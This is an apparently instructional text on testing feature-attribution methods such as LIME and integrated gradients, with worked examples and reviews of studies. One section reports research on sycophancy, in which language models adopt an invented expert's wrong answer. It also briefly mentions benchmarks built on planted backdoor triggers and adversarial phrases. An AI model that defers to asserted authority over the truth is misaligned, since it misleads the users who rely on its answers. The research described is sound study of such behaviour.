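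Researchers tested LIME, integrated gradients and simpler gradient methods on two types of network, BERT and LSTM, using three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token decided the label. In the second, the token counted only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decided the label. Some popular configurations did poorly even on the single-token shortcut, and no method was best in every case. The researchers recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model.

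A planted shortcut provides stronger evidence than the other tests because the tester knows the right answer. But a planted token is much simpler than most of what a classifier learns, so a method that finds one artificial word may still miss a writing style or a combination of ten ordinary words. The test also requires a new model, so it shows whether a method can find this kind of shortcut but not whether the map of an existing model is correct. The identification codes on scanned documents that Telnoff and colleagues studied are a useful middle case because they are real shortcuts with known positions.

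### Tests on language models

A related test adds irrelevant text. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 passages, each containing part of a story followed by a scientific statement, and added a question about the statement. For example, a passage might describe a woman returning to her village and then explain that photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves. The question would ask where photosynthesis occurs. An attribution of the model's answer should give more weight to the scientific statement than to the story.

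Their measure is the attribution on the relevant words of the statement minus the attribution on the story. They compared HETA, their own method, with nine others on four language models. HETA combines attention, the curvature of the output and the effect of masking each token. ContextCite is the closest of the nine to LIME, because it fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on versions of the text with parts removed.

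| Model | Integrated gradients | ContextCite | HETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | −0.34 | −0.12 | 4.80 |
| LLaMA | −0.28 | −0.09 | 5.10 |
| Phi-3 | −0.41 | −0.18 | 4.25 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.31 | −0.14 | 4.65 |

The negative scores mean that both older methods gave more attribution to the story than to the relevant words. For integrated gradients, this could be partly because the story always comes first. Nguyen and colleagues found that the opening tokens of a prompt often receive implausibly large attributions. Putting the science first in half of the passages would have separated the effect of position from the effect of content.

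HETA's scores are hard to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues say they scale the attributions in each passage to add up to 1, and HETA's attributions are never negative, so its score shouldn't exceed 1. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the size of HETA's lead is unreliable. The measure also checks agreement with words that two other language models marked as relevant. A language model might answer the question about photosynthesis from memory, in which case a faithful map wouldn't need to highlight the statement. Pramanik and colleagues also ran tests closer to deletion and insertion, which alter the text according to the attributions, and report that HETA did best on those too.

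### Why LIME and integrated gradients often agree

If two methods that work so differently highlight the same regions, it is tempting to treat the agreement as confirmation. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that for a smooth model some agreement follows from the mathematics. Their argument approximates the model by a linear one between the photo and the fill image that LIME uses for removed superpixels:

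f(x) ≈ f(fill) + Σ gᵤ × (xᵤ − fillᵤ)

where gᵤ is the average gradient for pixel u on the straight line between the two images. For a linear model, LIME's attributions equal integrated gradients summed over each superpixel, with the fill as the baseline. The linear approximation has the same integrated gradients as the model itself, because gᵤ is the average gradient that the method uses. LIME's attributions for the model should therefore be close to its summed integrated gradients.

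The approximation can be good even for a curved function. If LIME fills removed features with zeros and weights all copies equally, it gives 3 to each feature for x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), as integrated gradients does. But for x₁²·x₂ at the same point, LIME gives 6 to each feature, while integrated gradients gives 8 to x₁ and 4 to x₂.

Garreau and Mardaoui measured how well the methods agreed on 1,000 images from each of two collections. They used the Jaccard index to compare the five superpixels with the largest positive attributions under each method.

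| Images | Network | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 layer | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 layers | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 layers | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 layers | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 0.35 |

An index of 0.43 means that the two lists share about three of their five superpixels. For an image with 60 superpixels, two lists chosen at random would have an index of about 0.05. The overlap shrank as the networks became more complex, and the sizes of the attributions differed considerably even where the lists matched. Some of the disagreement could also come from LIME's random masks.

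Where the approximation holds, integrated gradients produces a similar list with much less computation, since Garreau and Mardaoui used 20 steps for it and 1,000 copies for LIME. The connection doesn't extend to random forests. It also requires both methods to use the same reference, and LIME's default fill differs from a black baseline.

Integrated gradients and LIME are related, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests. For example, both miss a region that resembles the reference.

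### When two maps disagree

Krishna and co-authors (2022) studied such conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They compared six methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, on four datasets. Their loosest measure counts how many of the top features two explanations share. Stricter ones also require the features to have the same sign, the same rank, or both. For example, if one map ranks the tufts first and the face second, and another reverses them, the maps agree fully on the top two features but not at all on their ranks.

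The methods often disagreed. When Krishna and co-authors asked data scientists how they dealt with this, many said they relied on improvised rules, such as preferring a familiar method. It is better to find out why the maps differ.

Both maps should explain the same score, such as the lynx logit, and use the same reference image. The signed pixel attributions should be summed within each LIME superpixel so that both maps describe the same regions. If the maps still differ, repeated LIME runs can show whether the difference is larger than the variation between runs, and using more steps for integrated gradients can show whether it remains. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so each map should be published with the choices behind it. Listing those choices side by side is often enough to explain the conflict.

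Some differences will remain because the methods measure different things. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole output to x₁, while LIME with equally weighted copies gives ½ to each feature. Running the function shows that small changes to x₂ don't affect the output, which is consistent with the integrated gradients result, but removing x₂ does, which is consistent with the LIME result.

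The same check works for a photo. If one map ranks the tufts first and the other ranks the sofa first, someone can grey out each region separately, then both together, and record the lynx score each time. Repeating the test with a second fill colour guards against unnatural images. The results may show that one map is wrong, or that the regions matter only in combination.

### The impossibility theorem

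In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for methods such as integrated gradients, using attributions to predict how a change to the input will affect the score may be no more reliable than random guessing. Such predictions include whether slightly raising a feature with a positive attribution will raise the score, and whether a feature with zero attribution can change without affecting the score.

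The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear in the sense that if a score is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The baseline lies outside the small range of values that the question is about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

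A single feature is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the question is about feature values between 0.8 and 1.2. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), so it depends only on the values of f at 0 and 1.

| Model | Score from 0 to 0.8 | Score from 0.8 to 1.2 | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | Rises |
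| B | 1.5x | 2 − x | 1 | Falls |
| C | 1.25x | 1 | 1 | None |
| D | −0.25x | x − 1 | 0 | Rises |

Models A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to a small change. A rule that uses only the attribution must give the same answer for both, so it can't be right about both. More precisely, a rule's worst-case probability of being right across models where the score rises, plus its worst-case probability across models where the score falls, is at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. Other features don't help, because by linearity, adding functions of those features doesn't change the attribution of x.

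Model D shows that a zero attribution doesn't mean a feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

The plain gradient distinguishes A from B, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B. For small enough changes, it is reliable where integrated gradients is not, but it fails to explain larger changes when the model saturates.

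The theorem doesn't apply directly to LIME, because LIME doesn't satisfy completeness. But the usual version of LIME, which only switches features on and off, fails on the same example. It would run models A and B only at x = 1 and x = 0, where their scores are the same, so it would give them the same attribution. In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues used a version of LIME that adds small random noise to the input. That version can distinguish the two models because it samples values close to 1.

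### How often the problem occurs

To test whether the problem extends beyond the theorem's worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 examples per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the effect on the output. They tested whether attributions could predict the effect's direction and identify unusually large effects. Integrated gradients was close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and the noise version of LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method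 was close to random.

The image result is less worrying for a reader who looks at whole regions, because the experiment used single pixels as features. Changing one pixel slightly has little effect on most classifiers, and other results also show that single pixels are the least reliable part of a map. The experiment didn't test whether the total attribution of a region such as an ear predicts the effect of covering it.

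### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, for example, one can try random values from that range and see whether the score changes. If the score's slope never exceeds L, the range has length δ, and the feature can change the score by at least ε, then n runs detect the effect with probability

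1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time, and the test never gives a false positive. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting the effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs. Checking whether the label stays the same when the whole watermark is grey takes only one run, but it answers a narrower question.

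*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) also bases attributions on the model's own probabilities. A token's attribution is the logarithm of a ratio between the response's probability given the full prompt and its probability when that token is unknown. The second probability is an average over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose the prompt contains "not", and the only other token that could fill its place is "very". The response has probability 0.4 with "not" and 0.05 with "very", and the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.12, so "not" gets an attribution of log(0.4/0.12) ≈ 1.2.

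This avoids both a zero embedding and a damaged prompt, because every alternative is a real token that is plausible according to the model. However, it changes only one token at a time, so if a prompt states the same fact twice, both statements may get little attribution. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight models but only seven prompts, too few to establish how it compares with other methods.

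### Replies to the theorem

Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues overstate the theorem when they summarise it as a proof that the two can't coexist. In the example, an attribution of 1 accurately describes how models A, B and C each rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. But the theorem rules out using that attribution to predict the effect of a different change in the input.

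In response, Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop completeness and the dummy axiom, which they consider too restrictive, and keep only linearity. They first define attributions for very simple functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and then build up other models as weighted sums of these functions. Different ways of dividing the credit for a box lead to several existing methods, so their approach still requires a choice, but about simpler functions.

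*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions in which a single group of features is correlated, and argues that complexity therefore isn't the only obstacle. It proposes attributing the score to groups of features instead of single ones, and builds networks that learn the groups during training. These networks would not explain an existing classifier, but the approach supports treating "not good" or the pixels of an ear as one unit.

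In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) focus on what the user already knows about the model. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction alone allows. For tabular data, they prove that even the plain gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because a differentiable function can bend sharply just beyond the input.

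The gradient becomes informative when the model's slope and curvature are limited to low enough values. Suppose a model has a single feature, a score of 0.9, a gradient of zero and a curvature of at most 1. Moving the feature by 0.5 can change the score by at most ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125, so the score stays above 0.77. Without the limit on curvature, it could fall to any value. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest publishing explanations together with information about how robust the model is. They consider the negative results most serious in legal and safety-critical settings, and less serious in debugging, where a map can help people choose what to test next.

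## Explaining one misclassified image and one misclassified text

Someone investigating a wrong prediction can work through seven steps:

1. Check that the prediction really is wrong.
2. Choose which score to explain.
3. Compute an integrated gradients map and a LIME map of that score.
4. Repeat both with other baselines, seeds and settings, and set aside anything that doesn't persist.
5. Write down a suspected cause and what it predicts about a specific edit to the input.
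6. Make the edit and run the classifier again.
7. Look for the same cause in other errors and in correct predictions.

The investigation sometimes ends at the first step, because datasets contain wrong labels and many photos show more than one thing. The photo that Ribeiro and colleagues explained with LIME shows both a Labrador and an acoustic guitar. If a dataset allowed only one label per photo, one of those answers would count as a mistake. The investigator has to write down the suspected cause before making the edit, because it is easy to think of a cause that fits a result one has already seen.

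### Which score to explain

In this invented example, a three-class classifier labels a photo of a husky in snow "wolf". The logits are 4 for wolf, 3 for husky and 0 for other, so the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. All three logits are zero at the baseline. The table gives the integrated gradients for three regions of the photo. Every region gets zero for "other", and the last column assumes that the logits grow steadily along the path.

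| Region | Wolf logit | Husky logit | Wolf minus husky | Wolf probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | +2.5 | +0.2 | +2.3 | +0.55 |
| Head | +1.0 | +2.3 | −1.3 | −0.19 |
| Rest | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.39 |

In the map of the wolf logit, both the snow and the head are positive. The map of the husky logit shows that the head is much stronger evidence for "husky" than for "wolf", but a reader who saw only the wolf map could conclude that this husky has a wolfish face. By linearity, the difference map equals the wolf map minus the husky map. In the difference map, the snow contributes 2.3 toward "wolf", the head contributes 1.3 toward "husky", and the rest of the photo makes no difference to the choice.

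The probability map leads to the same conclusion here, and *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) explains why. The paper proves a formula for Grad-CAM, a method that makes coarse heatmaps from a network's internal feature maps. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map E for the probability of class c is

p_c × Σ p_k × (E_c − E_k)

where the sum runs over the other classes k, and the maps inside the brackets are for logits. A probability map is therefore a weighted sum of difference maps, and the likeliest rivals get the most weight. At the husky photo, the comparison with "husky" has a weight of 0.27 and the comparison with "other" has 0.01.

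The same identity holds for the plain gradient, so it applies at every point on the path that integrated gradients follows, but the weights change along the path. At the baseline in the example, all three classes have a probability of ⅓, so "other" counts as much as "husky". In a network with 1,000 classes, the gradients early in the path may compare "wolf" with hundreds of labels that nobody would confuse with it.

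Researchers disagree about whether to explain logits or probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for probabilities, since training compares them with the correct answers and treats the logits as an intermediate step. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests maps on models with a planted trigger, chose logits for integrated gradients and similar methods because the maps then located the trigger better, though the difference shrank as the number of classes grew.

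Explaining a single logit has another weakness, because adding the same amount to every logit changes that logit but none of the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a network altered so that every logit depended strongly on one corner of its final feature map. Logit heatmaps that should have highlighted a football were badly distorted, while the probability heatmaps stayed the same. In the husky example, suppose the rest of the photo adds another 5 to all three logits. The logits become 9, 8 and 5. The wolf map now gives the rest of the photo +5.5, more than twice as much as the snow, but the difference map doesn't change.

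The difference in logits is therefore usually the best score for a mistake between two classes. The separate maps for each class are still worth keeping, because a region's contribution of +2.3 to the difference can come from either raising the wolf logit or lowering the husky logit.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, applied this to an ImageNet network that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. They broke the network's internal activations on beagle photos into ten recurring visual patterns, or concepts, then ran integrated gradients on the amount of each concept rather than on pixels. One concept strongly favoured "foxhound", although it came from photos of beagles. Another was important for the beagle logit but much less so for the difference between the two logits. Several concepts raised both logits by large amounts that partly cancelled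 in the difference, which suggests that they represent features common to hounds or dogs in general. When the comparison was with the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle".

They tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing the top two concepts from the activations. This moved the difference in logits further in the expected direction than removing two random concepts did. They advise against relying on the exact sizes of the attributions, because the ten concepts only approximate the activations.

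The choice is less obvious when several classes are close behind the wrong one. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) subtracts a summary of all the other logits, and offers three versions:

- The mean of the other logits, which in the husky example gives 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.
- The largest of the other logits, which gives 4 − 3 = 1.
- The logarithm of the sum of the other logits' exponentials, which gives 4 − 3.05 = 0.95.

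The last version equals the log-odds of "wolf" against everything else. The mean is a poor choice for explaining why a 1,000-class network classified a husky as a wolf, because 998 of the 999 logits in it belong to neither animal. *CASE* (2025) instead compares a class with the classes the model most often mistakes it for, and removes the part of the gradient they share.

LIME can explain the same difference. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so someone who can see only a model's probabilities can pass log(wolf/husky) to LIME as the score. Subtracting two finished LIME maps also works if both fits used the same copies and kept the same parts. The text package keeps ten words per class by default, so a word in one list may be missing from the other.

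The caption should state which question the map answers. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" are different questions, and that people can misread a map if they aren't told which one it answers. For example, fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu without being a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat".

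One test of how well a map explains why a model chose its top class over the runner-up is to black out the pixels that favour the runner-up and measure the top class's lead. In such a test on ImageNet photos with a ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 13.5, the lowest of five methods, and the best method scored 25.1.

### Testing the suspected cause

The hypothesis is that the snow caused the error in the invented photo. If the regions act independently and replacing each one has the same effect as setting it to the baseline, the attributions predict the result of every edit.

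| Edit | Wolf logit | Husky logit | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | Wolf |
| Replace the snow | 1.5 | 2.8 | Husky |
| Replace the head | 3 | 0.7 | Wolf |
| Replace the rest | 3.5 | 2.5 | Wolf |

The last two rows are controls. If replacing any large region changed the label to "husky", we would learn little about snow in particular from the first edit. Replacing the head should strengthen the error, a prediction unusual enough to be a good test.

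Real classifiers rarely match such figures exactly, but the direction and rough size should be right. If the label stays "wolf" after removing the snow, the attribution was misleading or the effect of one region depends on another. For instance, the network might use the snow only when the animal has pointed ears.

If the training photos of huskies mostly show lawns, replacing the snow with grass adds evidence for "husky" as well as removing evidence for "wolf". Sand or a wooden floor is therefore a useful second background to test. It also helps to put snow behind a husky that the classifier labels correctly. If the label changes to "wolf", snow can cause the error in that photo too.

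The seventh step needs correct predictions as well as errors. Suppose a test set has 200 huskies, and the classifier calls 39 of them wolves. Snow appears in 30 of those 39 photos, but that would not be evidence that snow caused the errors if most of the 200 photos had snow.

| Invented husky photos | Number | Labelled "wolf" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With snow | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Without snow | 150 | 9 | 6% |

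The error rate is ten times higher with snow. Replacing the snow in all 30 photos would show how many of these errors the snow causes. The other nine errors need a different explanation.

### The husky that became a wolf

The example imitates a real experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear method, using features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

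They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were right. The two errors were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photos with LIME maps. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

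| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Twelve students had suspected the snow from the photos alone, but all of them had suspected other patterns too. The students were more certain after seeing the maps, but no comparison group answered twice without maps, so part of the change could come from a second look at the same ten photos. The case is also easier than most real errors because the classifier used one cue that covered much of the picture and had an everyday name.

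The maps were accurate for this classifier. That conclusion is based on the design of the training set and the 60 further photos, which together make up the sixth and seventh steps.

### Guitars, jays and evidence that two classes share

The network labelled the acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME's map for that label highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that such a map should increase trust in the network, even though the label was wrong.

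The map doesn't explain the mistake, although it makes the mistake look reasonable. Acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so the fretboard could have raised both logits equally and contributed nothing to the choice between the labels. The logits also differed by only log(0.32/0.24) ≈ 0.29. A difference map would divide that small lead among the superpixels. The cause might be the colour of the guitar's body or a hand covering the sound hole.

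*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) describes a network that labelled a photo of a jay "little blue heron". The paper's method explains a prediction in words. It takes 130 candidate descriptions, finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to each one, and measures how fast the predicted class's logit rises in that direction. The top description was "wetland habitat", with a score of 0.059. The paper compares this method with two older ones, which picked phrases such as "bird in motion", whose scores were slightly negative. Most of the training photos of little blue herons show wetlands, so the background probably acted as a shortcut.

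The check against the training photos is valuable because many people would stop at the map, but it is weaker evidence than editing the image. Language models wrote the candidate descriptions, most of them from the class name alone, and wetlands are an obvious detail to mention for a heron. The score also concerns only the heron logit, so it doesn't show that the background favoured "heron" over "jay". Replacing the jay's background with a wood and running the network again would test both points.

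### One sentence through both methods

*ferret* (2022), a software package for comparing explanations of language models, gives real values from both methods for the example sentence "Great movie for a great nap!"

| Token | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Great (first) | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| movie | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| for | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| a | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| great (second) | −0.24 | 0.00 |
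| nap | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| ! | 0.06 | −0.03 |

*ferret* presents the sentence as positive and misclassified by the model as negative. Most readers would take it as a joke about a film that sent someone to sleep, in which case the model was right and the label is wrong. This example assumes the label is correct.

The package labels the values as an explanation of the class "Positive". If so, LIME's −0.24 means that the second "great" counted against a positive review, and its +0.17 means that "nap" counted in favour of one. The signs make much more sense for the class "Negative". Running the classifier once without "nap" would show which class the values explain, since that class's score should fall. This check takes seconds, and misreading the signs would reverse the explanation.

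LIME gives the most weight to the second "great", followed by "nap", while integrated gradients gives that "great" zero and ranks "movie" first. *ferret* also lists a version of integrated gradients called "x Input", which suggests that the plain version doesn't multiply the average gradient by the distance from the baseline. If so, the last column of the table holds average gradients, and its values needn't add up to any change in the score. Both explanations scored poorly on *ferret*'s own tests of faithfulness.

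Since the maps disagree, editing the text can show which is closer to the network's behavior. If the values are for "Negative", changing "nap" to "evening" should clearly lower the negative score according to LIME, but hardly at all according to integrated gradients. Deleting the second "great" should raise the negative score a lot according to LIME, while integrated gradients predicts no change. Changing "movie" to "film" should change the score only if the network responds to that particular word.

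The joke depends on "great" and "nap" together, and neither map can show such an interaction, as the "not good" example showed for LIME. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic the network uses. Comparing the model's predictions for four versions of the sentence would reveal the interaction. The probabilities of "Negative" below are invented.

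| | "evening" | "nap" | Effect of "nap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "long" | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| "great" | 0.05 | 0.70 | +0.65 |

In this example, "nap" has more than twice the effect after "great", so the network would be responding to the contrast between praise and sleep.

### Words that give a classifier away

Some of the most useful explanations are of correct predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are about atheism. Without the headers, the classifier used the names of people who posted often.

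High test accuracy hid the problem because the test posts came from the same newsgroups and had the same headers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore collected 819 web pages on each subject.

| Classifier | Newsgroup test posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained after removing many misleading words | 88.6% | 69.0% |

With two equally common classes, 57.3% is only slightly better than guessing. Removing the misleading words lowered accuracy on the newsgroups but raised it by twice as much on the web pages, which is strong evidence that those words were partly to blame. They weren't the only cause, as 69% is still far below 88.6%.

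Similarly, the word "charles" pushed a question classifier towards "yes or no", but this did no harm because the question began with "did" and the prediction was correct. Judging by the map, the name might cause an error in a question such as "how many points did charles oakley score?" Swapping "charles" for "michael" in both yes-or-no questions and "how many" questions would show whether the name alone can change the prediction.

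### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of test at scale. They used integrated gradients to find which words of a question three neural networks relied on, then wrote edits to exploit that reliance.

The first network answered questions about photos by choosing one of 3,000 common answers. The baseline kept the photo but emptied the question, so the attributions covered only the words. The analysis excluded questions where the network gave the same answer without any words. When such an answer is wrong, word attributions can't help much, and the photo is the place to look.

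One question was "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The network correctly answered "very". Few words had high attributions, and "symmetrical" wasn't one of them. When Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced it with "spherical", the answer was still "very". The network also gave that answer to "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building". The attributions had suggested that the network was ignoring most of the question, and the edits confirmed it.

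Across the whole dataset, the words with the highest attributions were often generic ones such as "what", "how" and "there". Deleting every word except "color" from all the questions left the network with more than half its original accuracy. Most of that remaining accuracy came from the photos, since the network was still about 44% accurate with no words at all. Replacing the subject of each question with an irrelevant noun such as "tweet" or "copyrights" was a more telling test. The answer didn't change in 75.6% of the questions that the network had originally answered correctly.

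They also put meaningless phrases in front of the questions. Some used words with high attributions, and others served as controls.

| Phrase added to the question | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original question | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | High attributions | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High attributions | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High attributions | 31.7% |
| "tell me" | Control | 51.3% |
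| "answer this" | Control | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | Control | 49.8% |

The first three phrases together reduced accuracy to 19%, and the three controls together reduced it to 46.9%. The controls were needed because any odd phrase might confuse a network. The larger drop from the first three phrases is evidence that the attributions identified words with real influence.

The second network answered questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations. When asked "which nation earned the most gold medals?", it chose "first", which picks the top row. The attribution of that choice fell mainly on the word "gold" and on a signal that matched the question to the table's columns. The answer was right only because the table listed the nations in order. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on a version of the dataset with altered tables, including reordered rows. Four meaningless phrases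 built from influential words lowered accuracy to 3.3%, compared with 27.1% for the controls.

For the third network, which finds answers in a passage of text, Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to predict errors. Earlier researchers had fooled such networks by adding a misleading sentence to the passage. In 1,000 attempts, the added sentence failed to fool the network 63% of the time when it lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise. The attributions helped predict which attacks would work, but they were far from reliable for any single attack.

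All three networks are old and much weaker than current language models, but the method still applies. Researchers can use a map to find words that may matter, then check whether they do by editing the text and comparing the result with a control.

### Sycophantic answers in language models

In their 2026 study of sycophancy, Nguyen and colleagues used the same combination of maps and interventions. Their prompts paired each of 285 multiple-choice questions with an invented expert who endorsed a wrong answer, with one version for each of the question's three wrong answers. The expert's text gave a short biography with credentials, and a claim such as "The correct answer is A".

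The expert's text had a larger share of the positive attribution in sycophantic answers than in correct ones. Within that text, the claim's share was also larger in four of the five models. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the claim more than to the credentials. This conclusion fits other research they cite, in which a user's stated expertise had a negligible effect on behaviour.

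The score being explained is the logit of whichever letter the model chose, which weakens this conclusion. When the model agrees with the expert, that letter appears in the claim, and it will get a high attribution there if the model tends to repeat letters from its prompt. When the model disagrees, the claim names a different letter. Some of the contrast between the two groups would therefore appear even if the expert's authority had no effect. The groups would have been easier to compare if the score in every prompt had been the logit of the expert's letter minus that of the correct one. Deleting the biography and keeping the claim would directly test the effect of the credentials.

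Moving the claim closer to the end of the prompt, without changing the wording, increased sycophancy in all five models by 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points. This edit separates the effect of the claim's position from the effect of its content, which an attribution summed over the claim can't do.

They also used the maps to change the models' behaviour. For up to 50 sycophantic answers in each setting, they replaced the five tokens with the highest attributions with padding and recorded how the network's internal state changed. They averaged these changes and added a multiple of the average to the internal state when the model answered. Agreement with the expert fell in all 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, in the best case from 96.1% to 25.1%.

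A model choosing at random among four letters would match the expert's wrong answer 25% of the time, and in the best setting for each model, four of the five ended within one percentage point of that figure. The fall in agreement could therefore mean that the intervention freed the models from the expert's influence, which would support the claim that the maps had found the cause, or that it damaged their ability to answer at all. The share of correct answers after the intervention would distinguish the two. The printed formula is also puzzling, because it adds the influence of the top tokens where one would expect it to be subtracted.

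### Common misreadings

**A highlighted region doesn't show which of its properties mattered.** Snow is white, smooth, cold-looking and usually at the bottom of the picture. The husky classifier also predicted "wolf" for light backgrounds without snow, so snow was only an approximate explanation. Yamauchi and colleagues give the example of a snake's body and its scaly texture, which occupy almost the same pixels, so covering one also covers the other. Editing one property at a time can separate such properties, for example by darkening the snow while keeping its texture, or by replacing it with white sand.

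**The map can't highlight a missing feature.** Suppose a fence hides the pale markings on the husky's face. The classifier may choose "wolf" partly because the markings are hidden, but no pixels show them, so the map's positive values will fall elsewhere. Comparing the map with those for correct predictions can help. If the head usually adds about 4 to the husky logit but adds only 2.3 here, the missing 1.7 is larger than wolf's lead of 1.

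**A convincing explanation may have no connection with the prediction.** Yamauchi and colleagues compared explanations of a photo that a network had labelled "brambling", a kind of finch. Two older methods gave "feeding on ground" and "birdseed". Both phrases fit the photo, which shows seeds on the ground, but they scored lower than "orange mottled plumage" on the measure of influence on the logit. A person reading a heatmap also makes up such phrases and picks the one that sounds most sensible. It helps to write down at least two explanations that fit the map, then choose an edit for which they predict different results. For the husky, "the snow looks like a wolf's habitat" and "the lower half of the picture is bright" predict different labels when the animal stands on a white studio floor.

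## Whether the maps help people find errors

A faithful map helps with errors only if people make better decisions with it than without it. Researchers test this by giving people a task, such as choosing between two classifiers or grading a photo of an eye, and measuring how well they do. The results depend heavily on the task and on whether participants already know what kind of flaw to look for.

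### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of the team's two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism would do better in the real world. The original classifier had the higher test accuracy, but the one trained without many misleading words did better on new web pages. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but weren't machine-learning experts. Each saw six posts, with up to six highlighted words per classifier, before choosing.

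Some workers saw the words LIME selected, and others saw words from a simpler method, which keeps deleting the most influential word until the prediction changes. Each setting had 100 workers. They were good at picking the better classifier in every setting, and did best with LIME.

They also did much better when an algorithm called *submodular pick* chose the posts than when the posts were chosen at random. The algorithm gives each word an importance equal to the square root of the word's total absolute attribution over all posts. It then adds posts one at a time, always choosing the one whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet covered. Suppose "Posting" has an importance of 3, "Host" 2, "God" 1.5 and "Re" 1. A post explained by "Posting" and "Host" is chosen first because it adds 5. A post explained by "Posting" and "Re" would then add only 1, so the algorithm instead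 picks one explained by "God", which adds 1.5.

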